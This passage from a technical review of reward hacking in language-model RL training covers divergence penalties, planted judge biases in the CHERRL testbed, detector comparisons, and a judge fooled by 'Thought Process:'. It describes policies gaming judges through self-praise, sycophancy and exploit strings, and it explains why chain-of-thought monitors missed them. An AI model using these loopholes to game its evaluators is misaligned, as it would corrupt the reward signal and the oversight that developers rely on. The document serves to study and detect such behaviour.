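Other changes can add to the total, but no policy with that share of exploits can have a smaller divergence. The chi-squared divergence, which weights large changes in probability much more heavily, is

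$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right] - 1,$$

or $(p-q)^2/(q(1-q))$ in this case. The table starts from one exploit in 10,000 rollouts and uses the same growth rate as the earlier worked example.

| Exploit's share | Step | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 23 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 1% | 46 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 10% | 70 | 0.6 | 100 |
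| 50% | 92 | 3.9 | 2,500 |
| 100% | – | 9.2 | 9,999 |

At a 1 percent share, the exploit adds 0.04 nats to a divergence that may already be several nats or more. A harmless habit can add over 40 times as much. If the policy starts to open every answer with a phrase that the starting model used in a fifth of them, the divergence rises by $\log 5$, or 1.6 nats. Even if the exploit took over completely, it would use no more than half of the 20-nat KL budget from the example above.

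Gradual drift in style can raise KL more than the rare exploit does. When a mild feature of style goes from 10 to 50 percent of answers, it adds about 0.5 nats, so twenty independent features that each change this much add about 10. The rare exploit adds less than that even when it takes over every rollout. However, improvements such as better medical advice also raise KL.

Gao and colleagues noted that a small, well-targeted change could substantially alter a policy's behavior within a small KL budget. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) adds that moving further from the starting model isn't always more dangerous, because a policy can also move in directions where the evaluator stays accurate. The danger depends on whether an exploit lies close to that model.

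A penalty has the same weakness. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, it adds a pull toward the starting log-odds $\ell_0$, so the growth equation becomes

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\left[k - b(\ell - \ell_0)\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the exploit's current log-odds and $b$ is the penalty coefficient times the step size. Growth stops when the log-odds have risen by $k/b$. In the coding example, where the exploit's advantage exceeds that of other rollouts by about 1.4, this limit is $1.4/\lambda$.

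*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses KL penalty coefficients of 0.04 and 0.001 in different experiments. At 0.04, the limit is 35, far above the 9.2 that the exploit needs to reach half of all rollouts, so the penalty would only delay that point from step 92 to about step 107. At 0.001, the delay would be less than a step. Keeping the exploit to 1 percent of rollouts would require a coefficient of about 0.3, which would hold back a good strategy just as much if it started out equally rare.

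A developer who already computes the log-ratios to get their average can also use them to choose which rollouts to read. By the time the exploit reaches 1 percent of responses, the policy gives exploiting responses about 100 times their original probability, and this increase may come from a few tokens where the exploit begins. Sorting rollouts by their largest single-token log-ratio could put exploiting responses near the top of the list, though harmless responses with unusual wording would also rank high.

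### Why chi-squared is hard to estimate

The chi-squared column rises from 0.008 to 100 while the exploit is still in a tenth of rollouts or fewer, so it could give a developer early warning. But almost all of that rise comes from a few responses, which makes an estimate from a single batch noisy. At a 1 percent share, each exploit has a probability ratio of 100, and a batch of 256 rollouts contains between two and three exploits on average. The true value is then about 1, with a standard error of about 0.6 for one batch, and about 8 percent of batches contain no exploits and give an estimate near zero.

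The problem is much worse with real responses, because training changes everything else about them too. The chi-squared divergence is always at least $e^{D_{\text{KL}}} - 1$, so after 20 nats of ordinary training it exceeds 480 million, and an exploit's contribution of 1 or even 100 is too small to notice. Computing the figures in the table requires sorting rollouts into exploits and others, and a developer who can do that could just count the exploits instead. Chi-squared is more promising as a penalty, because its steep rise discourages the policy from making a rare response common.

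### When KL allows unlimited proxy reward

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can't guarantee a good outcome if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential distribution. In that case, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence from the starting model, but their true quality is no better than the starting model's.

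The construction takes the rare responses with reward above a high level $t$ and raises their combined probability to $c/t$. Together they add at least about $c$ to the average reward, however high $t$ is. The KL cost is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{P(R>t)},$$

which shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, because for a heavy-tailed reward the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$. For example, let the chance of a reward above $t$ be $t^{-3}$. Responses with rewards above 1,000 then have a starting probability of one in a billion. Raising it to 1 percent adds at least 10 to the average reward and costs about 0.15 nats. With $t$ at one million, the same gain costs only 0.0003 nats.

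If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the penalty can raise true quality without limit when that quality has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues therefore tested whether the scores of two open reward models were light-tailed. They appeared to be, apart from one ambiguous test on random text. Using the best adversarial text they found in 1 percent of responses would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence for a gain of only about 0.02. This is fairly good evidence against the catastrophic case for those two models, though a stronger search might find worse texts.

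Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the proxy's errors aren't independent of quality. The theorem also proves only that bad policies with low divergence exist, not that training will find them.

Rewards with a maximum, such as test results or rubric scores from 0 to 1, rule out the catastrophic case, but KL still doesn't provide a useful guarantee. For a reward between 0 and $R_{\max}$, a standard inequality that Aminian and colleagues apply limits the change in average reward to $R_{\max}\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$. Beyond 2 nats, this limit exceeds the whole range of the reward, so it adds no constraint.

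One reply to Kwa and colleagues is to replace KL with another divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Rényi divergence, a family that includes KL as a limiting case and gives large probability ratios more weight at higher orders. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that limiting this divergence keeps the reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions. At order 2, it equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$, so the exploit at a 1 percent share measures 0.68 nats, compared with 0.04 under KL. In their experiments, which included artificially heavy-tailed rewards and attacks on the reward through particular tokens, higher orders kept proxy and gold reward closer together than KL did.

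The starting model is another difficulty. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies a starting policy that imitates a trusted one by Bayesian prediction. In unfamiliar situations, a good imitator has to remain uncertain and give some probability to many actions, including ones the trusted policy would never take. The KL limit therefore has to be fairly tight to keep a policy from reaching near-maximal reward, and the limit can be loosened only extremely slowly as the imitator gets more training data.

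### Chi-squared as a penalty

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the observation that a proxy usually tracks true reward on ordinary behavior. They measure this by the correlation $r$ between the two rewards under the starting policy, and they count a run as hacking if true reward ends up below the starting policy's. Their main theorem bounds the change in true reward from below:

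$$\frac{\Delta R_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta R_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in average reward since the start, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation under the starting policy. Thus only the part of a proxy gain that exceeds a margin counts as real, and this margin grows with the divergence.

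The coding example shows why a high correlation between proxy and true reward gives little protection. Suppose the exploit always passes the tests but has a true reward of zero, and other attempts succeed 35 percent of the time. If the starting model exploits the tests once in 10,000 rollouts, the correlation is 0.9998. At full takeover, the proxy has gained about 1.36 standard deviations, but the margin is 2.10, so the theorem allows true reward to fall by 0.73 standard deviations. This is almost exactly the drop that occurs when every honest solution disappears.

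For agents that take many actions, Laidlaw and colleagues measure divergence in occupancy, meaning how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. They do this because small changes in each action can lead to very different situations later. In a simulation of insulin treatment, policies trained with a penalty on occupancy divergence clearly improved on the starting policy, while those trained with a penalty on action divergence alone did not. The two approaches are the same for single chatbot responses.

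The language model experiments give stronger evidence for using a penalty than for choosing chi-squared over KL. Median true reward was 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 9.16 with none, while the starting policy scored 16.37. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27). These figures also use the best coefficient for each penalty, which a developer could identify only by measuring true reward.

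*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) makes a theoretical case for adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty when training on a fixed set of preferences. If the maximum reward is ten times the penalty coefficient, the best policy under KL alone can make a response up to about 22,000 times more probable. With both penalties, the factor is about 11, apart from constants. An exploit that starts with a probability of one in 10,000 could therefore become the dominant response under KL alone, but would reach only about 0.1 percent with both penalties. The combined penalty also limits rare good answers to the same increase.

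Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, argue that Laidlaw and colleagues' method gives only a weak worst-case guarantee. They instead train the policy against the worst true reward that still has the stated correlation with the proxy. The resulting penalty is similar, but it subtracts the square of the average normalized proxy reward from the chi-squared term. Their policies had better worst-case results in five environments. But the method requires developers to assume a value of $r$ and estimate occupancy accurately. Both methods approximate occupancy divergence with a separate network, so developers have to trust one more learned model. The correlation also doesn't constrain the true reward where the starting policy never goes.

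### Coding runs without a KL penalty

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a KL penalty as the most popular form of regularization for training on human feedback as of 2026. Recipes for mathematics and code vary more. According to *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), KL and entropy terms "often hurt rather than help" in rule-based training when the reward for the reasoning process is informative enough. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics, was trained without the penalty because the policy and a reference model wouldn't both fit in the memory of the two GPUs used for training.

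*iGRPO*, by contrast, keeps the penalty. In controlled experiments in *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO collapsed under sparse rewards without a KL penalty, but that penalty measured distance from the policy that generated the latest rollouts, not from the starting model. Such a penalty steadies each update but doesn't stop many small updates from adding up to a large divergence from the starting model. These recipes show that dropping the penalty is an established choice in training on tests, but there are too few of them to tell how common it is.

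*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual argument for dropping the KL penalty. The penalty keeps the policy where a learned reward model is reliable, which is unnecessary when a program checks the answers. This argument holds when the check is sound, but a test function that the policy can overwrite is reliable only on responses that don't overwrite it, so it has the same problem as a learned reward model. Still, an ordinary KL penalty does little to slow a rare exploit, so dropping it loses less protection than the argument's critics might fear.

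The developer also loses a measurement, because software that never loads the starting model can't log the divergence from it. Restoring the measurement takes little extra compute. The developer can keep the starting checkpoint, save the policy's token probabilities with a sample of rollouts, and have the starting model score the same text every ten steps or so. The scoring requires no new responses or weight updates, and it can run on another machine when memory is short.

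A divergence of 0.04 nats doesn't reveal the share of rollouts that use the exploit, so that share needs a separate measurement. A text search of the rollouts can provide it for known exploits, but unknown ones still require reading transcripts and running gold evaluations.

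## Detectors compared on judge-graded runs with a known onset

To measure how well a detector times its alarms, someone has to know when exploitation really began. In judge-graded training nobody usually does, so Wang and colleagues built a testbed in which they plant the flaw themselves. The medical example comes from this testbed, which they call CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL). It rewards each response with

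$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b.$$

Here $J_{\text{clean}}$ is a judge's rubric score from 0 to 1, and $b$ is 1 if another judge finds the planted feature and 0 otherwise. The bonus size $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main runs.

The experiments used two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, a collection of instruction-following tasks. Each run had one of four planted biases, which reward particular words or phrases (lexical), a polite or reassuring closing (tone), the model's praise of its own answer (self-praise), or a rigid three-part structure (format). Qwen3-4B, the only policy model trained, exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. It didn't exploit the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench, probably because those patterns are rare in answers to such prompts.

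Exploitation lowered the models' benchmark scores. Clean training on VerInstruct raised the model's score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, from 31.7 to 33.3, while the three hacked models scored between 23.7 and 27.3. Self-praise on HealthBench took hold only after 460 steps, but that model's score still fell from 42.8 at the start of training to 36.1 at the end.

### How the testbed defines onset

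The onset depends on two measures. The reward gap is the average of $J_{\text{biased}} - J_{\text{clean}}$ over the responses at a step. Shortcut prevalence is the share of high-scoring responses in which a text search finds the planted pattern. Wang and colleagues smooth both measures over five steps and pair each gap threshold (0.08, 0.10 or 0.12) with each prevalence threshold (15, 20, 25 or 30 percent). The first step at which both measures reach their thresholds is a candidate onset, which gives twelve candidates. The reference onset is the most common candidate, with ties going to the earlier step, and the earliest and latest candidates form an interval around it.

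Because each bonus is worth 0.5, a gap of 0.08 to 0.12 means 16 to 24 percent of responses earn the bonus. Onset here is therefore later than it would be under a 2 percent threshold, but earlier than under the 50 percent threshold common in coding experiments.

The prevalence condition is weaker than it looks, because the high-scoring group contains far more shortcuts than the batch as a whole. A response counts as high-scoring if its total is at least 0.99, and a response that gets the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to reach that, while one without the bonus needs 0.99. In five of the six runs, the reference onset is the earliest of the twelve candidates, so a detector that picks a later step in the interval is marked wrong even when its answer is reasonable.

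| Run | Odds ratio | Reference onset | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |

Five of the experimenters also labeled 120 responses from four of the runs without knowing which step each came from. All five gave the same label (absent, weak or dominant) to 71 percent of the responses, and nearly all the disagreements were between neighboring labels. This suggests that people can recognize these shortcuts fairly consistently, but it doesn't test the exact onset steps. Each setting appears to have been trained only once, though Deng and colleagues found that onset varies between repeated runs of a coding recipe.

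### Which shortcuts the policy finds early

Wang and colleagues call how quickly a policy finds a bias the bias's discoverability, and they explain it by how often the planted pattern appears in good answers. The odds ratio in the table measures this over the first 60 steps. It is the odds that a successful response (one with a clean score above 0.5) contains the pattern, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. If 10 percent of unsuccessful responses praise themselves, an odds ratio of 0.53 means that about 5.6 percent of successful ones do.

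The growth equation gives a reason to expect the odds ratio to affect onset, because a shortcut's advantage includes both the bonus and any difference in clean score between responses with and without the shortcut. If the shortcut mostly appears in poor answers, their low clean scores offset part of the bonus. Within each dataset, runs with a higher odds ratio had an earlier onset. Across all six runs, the rank correlation is −0.83, and a correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time.

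Wang and colleagues report that the relationship held at every bonus size in further runs, but their figures for the two shortcuts they retested don't support this. With bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the format shortcut had a higher odds ratio than the HealthBench lexical one (0.88 against 0.79, and 0.95 against 0.87) but a much later onset (step 316 against 133, and 262 against 70). The odds ratio also ignores how common a pattern is at the start, which Wang and colleagues use to explain the two settings without hacking. A forecast based on the odds ratio would also come late, since the tone shortcut's onset was at step 68, only eight steps after the end of the period that the ratio covers.

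### How abruptly the shortcuts spread

Reward exploitation can also develop abruptly in judge-graded training. In five of the six runs, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40 percent in the 100 steps after onset. In the HealthBench lexical run, the share of responses with the rewarded closing phrase reached 20 percent at step 93, 40 percent at step 103 and 60 percent at step 111. Its log-odds rose by about 0.1 per step in both intervals, the same rate as in the earlier worked example of an abrupt coding exploit.

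The planted bonus may account for this speed, because it is a yes-or-no reward worth half the judge's scale. Suppose clean scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a fifth of responses contain the pattern. A bonus of 0.5 gives those responses an advantage about 1.8 standard deviations higher than the rest, compared with 0.1 for a phrase that adds 0.02. Even the smallest bonus used, 0.3, gives a difference of about 1.3, so none of the runs tested the mild biases expected to cause gradual drift.

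Runs without a planted bonus look more gradual. In the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the exploitation rate with the weak judge rose during training. When Yang and colleagues trained on science rubrics, the gold score peaked near step 200 and fell 21.5 points by step 600, or about 5 points per 100 steps. But these figures are averages over many criteria, and several abrupt exploits that begin at different times can together produce a gradual decline.

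The format run was the exception in CHERRL. Its shortcut took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent of responses, a growth rate of roughly 0.004 per step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to low exploitability, meaning that the pattern is hard for the model to produce. When asked directly for each pattern, Qwen3-4B produced the format in 66 percent of trials, compared with 95 percent for self-praise, 99 percent for tone and 100 percent for the lexical pattern.

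A success rate of 66 percent seems too high to explain why growth was about 25 times slower than in the lexical run. If a third of attempts fail, the average bonus falls by a third, and growth should slow by a similar amount. The format shortcut also spread at the same speed whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0, so something other than the bonus may have been driving it, such as a clean judge that also rewards orderly answers. Counting the same structure in the run without a planted bias would help to settle this.

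### Searching the log for the onset

Wang and colleagues compared eight detectors on the six hacked runs. None had access to the clean score, the bonus or the reference onset. Their own Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA) performed best. It is a language model with tools for reading rollouts, counting patterns, running Python and tracking hypotheses. Its log contains the step, prompt, response, total score and rubric for each rollout.

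RHDA compares early and late responses to find a pattern that has become more common, then searches for the step where the increase began. In one trial on the HealthBench lexical run, it sampled checkpoints across the run and found that later answers often ended by telling the user to "feel free" to ask more. It counted the phrase at several checkpoints to narrow down where the rise began, read many responses from that range, and chose step 91, which matches the reference onset. A human auditor can use the same method.

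Four of the other detectors were Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with different models. They received the same log and could write their own analysis scripts. The remaining two were chain-of-thought monitors, which read the policy's reasoning and final answer in three rollouts at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. One of them also received the total score.

In the table, the summed error is the total distance from the reference onsets, and the next column includes only the distance outside the intervals. Both columns exclude runs the detector missed.

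| Detector | Runs missed | Summed error, steps | Steps outside interval | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 120 | 11 | $0.05 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 167 | 20 | – |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 198 | 80 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 0 | 269 | 86 | $1.54 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 0 | 274 | 224 | $1.56 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 0 | 420 | 329 | $0.46 |
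| Chain-of-thought monitor | 3 | 217 | 172 | $0.003 |
| The same monitor with scores | 3 | 300 | 255 | $0.003 |

The total error of 120 steps understates the accuracy of RHDA's best version. The format run accounts for 82 of those steps, even though the estimate there, step 383, lies well inside that run's wide interval. Errors on the other five runs total only 38 steps. Claude Code with the same underlying model did worse, so RHDA's tools and search procedure probably helped.

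The ranking of the other agents is less certain, because a single run can determine it. The format run accounts for 180 of Opus's 274 steps of error, and the HealthBench self-praise run accounts for 302 of Haiku's 420.

Every run in the comparison contained hacking, so the zeros in the table are weak evidence of reliability. A detector that reported hacking in every log would also miss nothing. Wang and colleagues had two runs in which the policy never exploited the bias, as well as runs trained without a bias, but the comparison doesn't include them, so it gives no false alarm rate.

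A detector can also find about the right step but misidentify the shortcut. On the tone run, RHDA's best version placed the onset at step 75 but described the shortcut as padding with commentary about the answer. Claude Code with Sonnet correctly identified the conversational closing and the exact onset, step 68. To repair the judge, a developer needs the correct description more than the exact step.

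### Why the chain-of-thought monitors missed half the runs

Both monitors missed the shortcuts in all three HealthBench runs. Sparse sampling is an unlikely cause, because the shortcuts became common. Once 60 percent of answers contain the rewarded closing, a random sample of three answers has a 94 percent chance of including at least one example, and the monitors sampled several later steps. Their samples almost certainly included the shortcut repeatedly, but neither monitor identified it.

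A medical answer that ends by inviting further questions is suspicious only when nearly every late answer in the run ends that way and few early ones did. The monitors judged each step separately, so they couldn't count how often a phrase appeared across the run. Access to the score didn't help either, because a good answer should also get a high score.

The two monitors did raise alarms on VerInstruct, but they flagged self-praise 146 and 188 steps before the reference onset, possibly because they misclassified ordinary attention to the instructions as an attempt to please the judge. When Wang and colleagues repeated the trials, the standard deviation of the estimated onset was roughly 160 steps for the monitor without scores, 120 for the monitor with scores, and 8 for RHDA.

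The monitors processed about a sixteenth as many tokens as RHDA, so the comparison is between two whole procedures and is not good evidence that reasoning text is useless. A monitor that compared reasoning from early and late steps might have detected the change.

### Dating an onset and raising an alarm

RHDA worked on finished logs. When it dated the tone shortcut to step 75, it could use answers from hundreds of steps later to confirm that the pattern had persisted. A developer at step 75 of a live run doesn't have those answers. Dating the onset with an error of seven steps therefore doesn't mean that RHDA would have raised an alarm within seven steps, and an estimate that falls before the reference onset doesn't mean that it would have given early warning.

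A fair test of early warning would cut off each log at successive steps and record when the detector first raised an alarm. The search-budget experiments suggest that RHDA might do much worse on such a test. When Wang and colleagues allowed it only a few tool calls, it placed the onset of the self-praise shortcut on VerInstruct and the tone shortcut on HealthBench near the end of the run, where the shortcuts were most obvious. In an exploratory trial, an agent with a weaker model compared little more than the first and last checkpoints of the VerInstruct lexical run and dated the onset to step 631, over 500 steps late.

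Running RHDA every 25 steps of a 630-step training run would take 25 searches and cost about $1.15 at the reported price. False alarms are a greater worry than cost. If each search of a healthy run had a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm, 25 independent searches would have a 72 percent chance of raising at least one.

Some developers already audit training jobs repeatedly while they run. This combines monitoring during training with auditing afterwards, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* treats as separate approaches. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions in 147 training environments. The auditors searched for signs of exploitation, such as attempts to read the grader's files. They also looked for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually meant that a constant answer was earning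 a minimum reward. For the three best sessions in each environment, they reconstructed the submitted work and checked what it did.

Such audits can catch exploits that persist, but an abrupt one may take over between them. If a training step takes two minutes, a day contains 720 steps, and all six CHERRL shortcuts appeared in fewer steps than that. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) pairs regular audits with a grader inside the training loop that sets the reward of confirmed hacks to zero. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent of trajectories throughout the final run, though this figure excludes hacks that the checks missed.

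### A collapse that nobody planned

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a case in which the judge's flaw was real. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared each response with a reference answer, and the reward was 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. During training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged, unlike in a run that didn't collapse.

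The policy had stopped answering the questions. On 5,000 new questions, 94.26 percent of its responses consisted only of the words "Thought Process:", and most of the rest were similar openings with nothing after them. The judge accepted about 90 percent of these responses, so the average reward was about 0.9.

The run's KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, was too weak to prevent this. Even if the starting model had given that bare opening only once in a million responses, raising its frequency to 94 percent would add about 13 nats of KL, and the penalty would subtract only about 0.13 from the reward. In this case KL was more useful to monitor than as a penalty, and response length was an even clearer warning.

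An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the judge's flaw, because its grades on normal answers agreed closely with those of human graders. Cohen's kappa was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But the judge accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer to between 67 and 91 percent of questions, depending on the benchmark. Newer judges can have similar flaws that are triggered by different strings. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted the same phrase on only 3.2 percent of mathematics problems but accepted a lone opening brace on 84.7 percent.

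Whether training finds such a hole also depends on the policy. Lyu and colleagues define exposure as the share of the starting policy's responses that follow a pattern, multiplied by the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. With 256 rollouts per step, a pattern that makes up 2 percent of responses and that the judge wrongly accepts 60 percent of the time produces about three rewards per step.

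They tested this measure on a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and seven yes-or-no judges. Because the policy almost never produced the patterns naturally, they first fine-tuned it on examples of 14 of them. One or more patterns took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, but in only 6 was it also the one the judge accepted most often. Onset came about twice as late when exposure was half as high, a much stronger effect than the logarithm in the growth equation predicts.

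All 12 runs used hard prompts, where an accepted exploit earned about 2.6 times as much advantage as on easy prompts. This supports the earlier argument that exploits spread fastest where honest success is rare, although the hard and easy problems also came from different sources.

The first exploit to appear may not last. In three of four further runs in which the policy learned two patterns, the later one had replaced the first by step 300. The judge accepted the later pattern more often, but the policy had produced it less often at the start. CHERRL plants a single bias in each run, so its detectors have only been tested on runs with one onset. When one exploit replaces another, a developer who stopped looking after fixing the first would miss the second.

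## Which signals transfer between coding and judge-graded training

Researchers have tried most of these detectors in only one kind of task. CHERRL's log-reading agent, for example, dated planted biases in judge-graded runs but has no record on coding. A developer who trains one model on both kinds of task would want to know which detectors to reuse, and "transfer" can mean three things here:

- Method transfer means that a technique works in the other kind of task after the developer refits it to new examples or resets its threshold.
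- Detector transfer means that one fitted detector, with the same weights, prompt and threshold, works in both.
- Predictive transfer means that an alarm in one kind of task forecasts exploitation in the other.

Suppose a developer has a probe trained to recognize overwritten test functions. Training a second probe on flattering medical answers relies on method transfer, and running the coding probe on those answers relies on detector transfer. With predictive transfer, the developer could predict flattery from a rise in coding flags, without reading the medical answers. The evidence is fairly good for method transfer and mixed for detector transfer, and there is very little for predictive transfer.

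### One model in three hackable tasks

Wong and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison, because they trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks with different loopholes. Two of them, test overwriting and biography writing, appeared earlier. In the third, a patient's question ends with a leading question that suggests a diagnosis, and the suggestion is right half the time. An answer earns 1.0 if it agrees with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 if it agrees with the patient's wrong suggestion. The model learned sycophancy, agreeing with the patient whether or not the suggestion was right, even though correct answers earn twice as much. It also wrote phrases such as "You're absolutely right" more often, although they weren't part of the reward criteria.

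Wong and colleagues built two probes for each task with the same architecture. They trained the refitted probe on labeled responses from the starting model and from three runs in which the model had already hacked. They trained the general probe on existing examples of a related fault: deception for coding, sycophancy for medical chat, and hallucination for biographies. They also used a judge, Qwen3 235B, as a monitor. Its prompt described reward hacking in general terms and explained how the task was scored, but did not reveal the loophole. The table gives each monitor's AUC before anyone trained against it.

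| Task | Refitted probe | General probe | Judge as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test overwriting | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Medical sycophancy | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Biographies | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

The first column is good evidence that the method transfers, though the biography figure comes from only 93 responses. However, the refitted probes needed labeled examples from hacked runs, which a developer watching a first run doesn't have. The general probes don't need these examples, but they did much worse outside coding.

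The judge was nearly the same detector in every task, since only its threshold and the paragraph about scoring changed. With false alarms at 3 to 4 percent, it caught 67 percent of the hacks in coding but only 14 percent in medical chat. In biographies, no threshold kept false alarms that low. Even at the strictest threshold, which counted only the highest suspicion score, it flagged 10 of 34 hacked biographies and 15 of the other 59. Letting the judge reason before scoring slightly lowered its AUC on both of these tasks.

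These differences strongly affect whether an alarm can detect hacking. Suppose hacking rises from nothing to 10 percent of a batch of 256 independent rollouts. In coding, the share of flagged responses rises by 6.4 percentage points, more than five standard errors. In medical chat it rises by 1.1 points, about one standard error, so a developer would need to average roughly 30 batches for an equally clear signal. In biographies it rises by 0.4 points, far less than one standard error.

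Missing information is a likely cause. Any reader of the code can see a replaced test function, but recognizing a wrong diagnosis or an invented award year takes medical or historical knowledge. The monitor didn't receive the physician's answer or the Wikipedia text that the reward used. Supplying them would probably help, but the monitor would then be a gold evaluation.

In the coding task, test overwriting was almost absent at the start, whereas the starting model already agreed with some wrong diagnoses, and hacking grew gradually in both judge-graded tasks. A monitor for those tasks has to detect a change in a rate, which is harder than detecting a new behavior. Qwen3-4B trained without written reasoning in all three tasks, so the experiment provides no evidence about chain-of-thought monitors.

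### Design lessons in the other two tasks

Wong and colleagues then tested whether lessons from coding would improve monitors that influence training in the other two tasks. They lowered the thresholds to catch more hacks, replaced hard prompts with easier ones, used a stronger judge, and dropped responses flagged by a probe from the update instead of penalizing them. In coding, easier problems had cut the share of unmonitored runs that hacked from 100 to 60 percent and delayed the onset of hacking by about 70 steps on average, which is consistent with the growth equation.

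In medical chat, these changes worked for both monitors. Hacking fell by 22 percentage points with the probe and 23 with the judge, to about the level of a run without the loophole. In biographies, the improved judge eliminated nearly all the hacking, a fall of 86 points, while the improved probe cut it by only 9. The probe had caught 68 percent of hacks in the test before training, but only about 30 percent of those that emerged during training. For this probe, easier prompts and dropping flagged responses made the results slightly worse.

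So the same recipe can succeed in one judge-graded task and mostly fail in another, and the accuracy figures didn't predict which. The general probe and the original judge had almost the same AUC on biographies. In a 2026 conference abstract, Wong and colleagues wrote that better designs cut hacking from 70–100 percent to zero in the new tasks. In their fuller text of November 2026, they wrote more cautiously that no intervention fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance. A monitor's success as a penalty also doesn't show how well it would work as a passive alarm.

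### Stress-testing the evaluator

A different method changes the response and watches the score. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, rewrite each answer in ten ways. Five versions change its format, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points, and five change its wording but keep the format. If $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ are the average losses of score from the two kinds of rewriting, the test statistic is

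$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}} + \Delta_{\text{cnt}} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The test flags an answer when $G$ exceeds 0.6. In one of their examples, a sound summary loses 0.08 from reformatting and 0.15 from rewording, so $G$ is about 0.35.

When rewording raises the score, $G$ can exceed its intended range. Akter and colleagues define it as lying between 0 and 1, but in the matching example of an exploit, the losses are 0.31 and −0.12, which makes $G$ about 1.6. They also prove a lower limit on the gap between the judge's score and true quality, but for this example the limit is negative and guarantees nothing. The test may still work as a rule of thumb.

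Their full detector combines this test with a check on reasoning and with correlation tracking, which raises an alarm when the agreement between proxy scores and true scores across answers drops. They evaluated it on language models trained for four tasks, including summarization and question answering, with GPT-4 or Llama-3-70B as the judge. Separate experiments covered game-playing and simulated-control agents.

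| Setting | Labeled cases | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games and simulated control | 2,156 episodes | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| Language models, headline figures | 1,200 answers | 74.2% | 78.6% |
| Language models, four tasks pooled | 1,200 answers | 71.7% | 75.2% |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. The headline figures match those for summarization with GPT-4 as the judge, so the pooled row is a better guide. Even the pooled precision depends on exploits being common. They made up about 17 percent of the answers, which implies a false alarm rate of about 6 percent. If they made up 1 percent, only about one flag in nine would be correct.

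### Does correlation tracking transfer directly?

Akter and colleagues conclude that correlation tracking transfers directly between the two settings, with an AUC of 0.82 for agents and 0.80 for language models, but that the rewriting tests must be redesigned. For agents, the equivalent of reformatting is a small change to the physics of the simulation.

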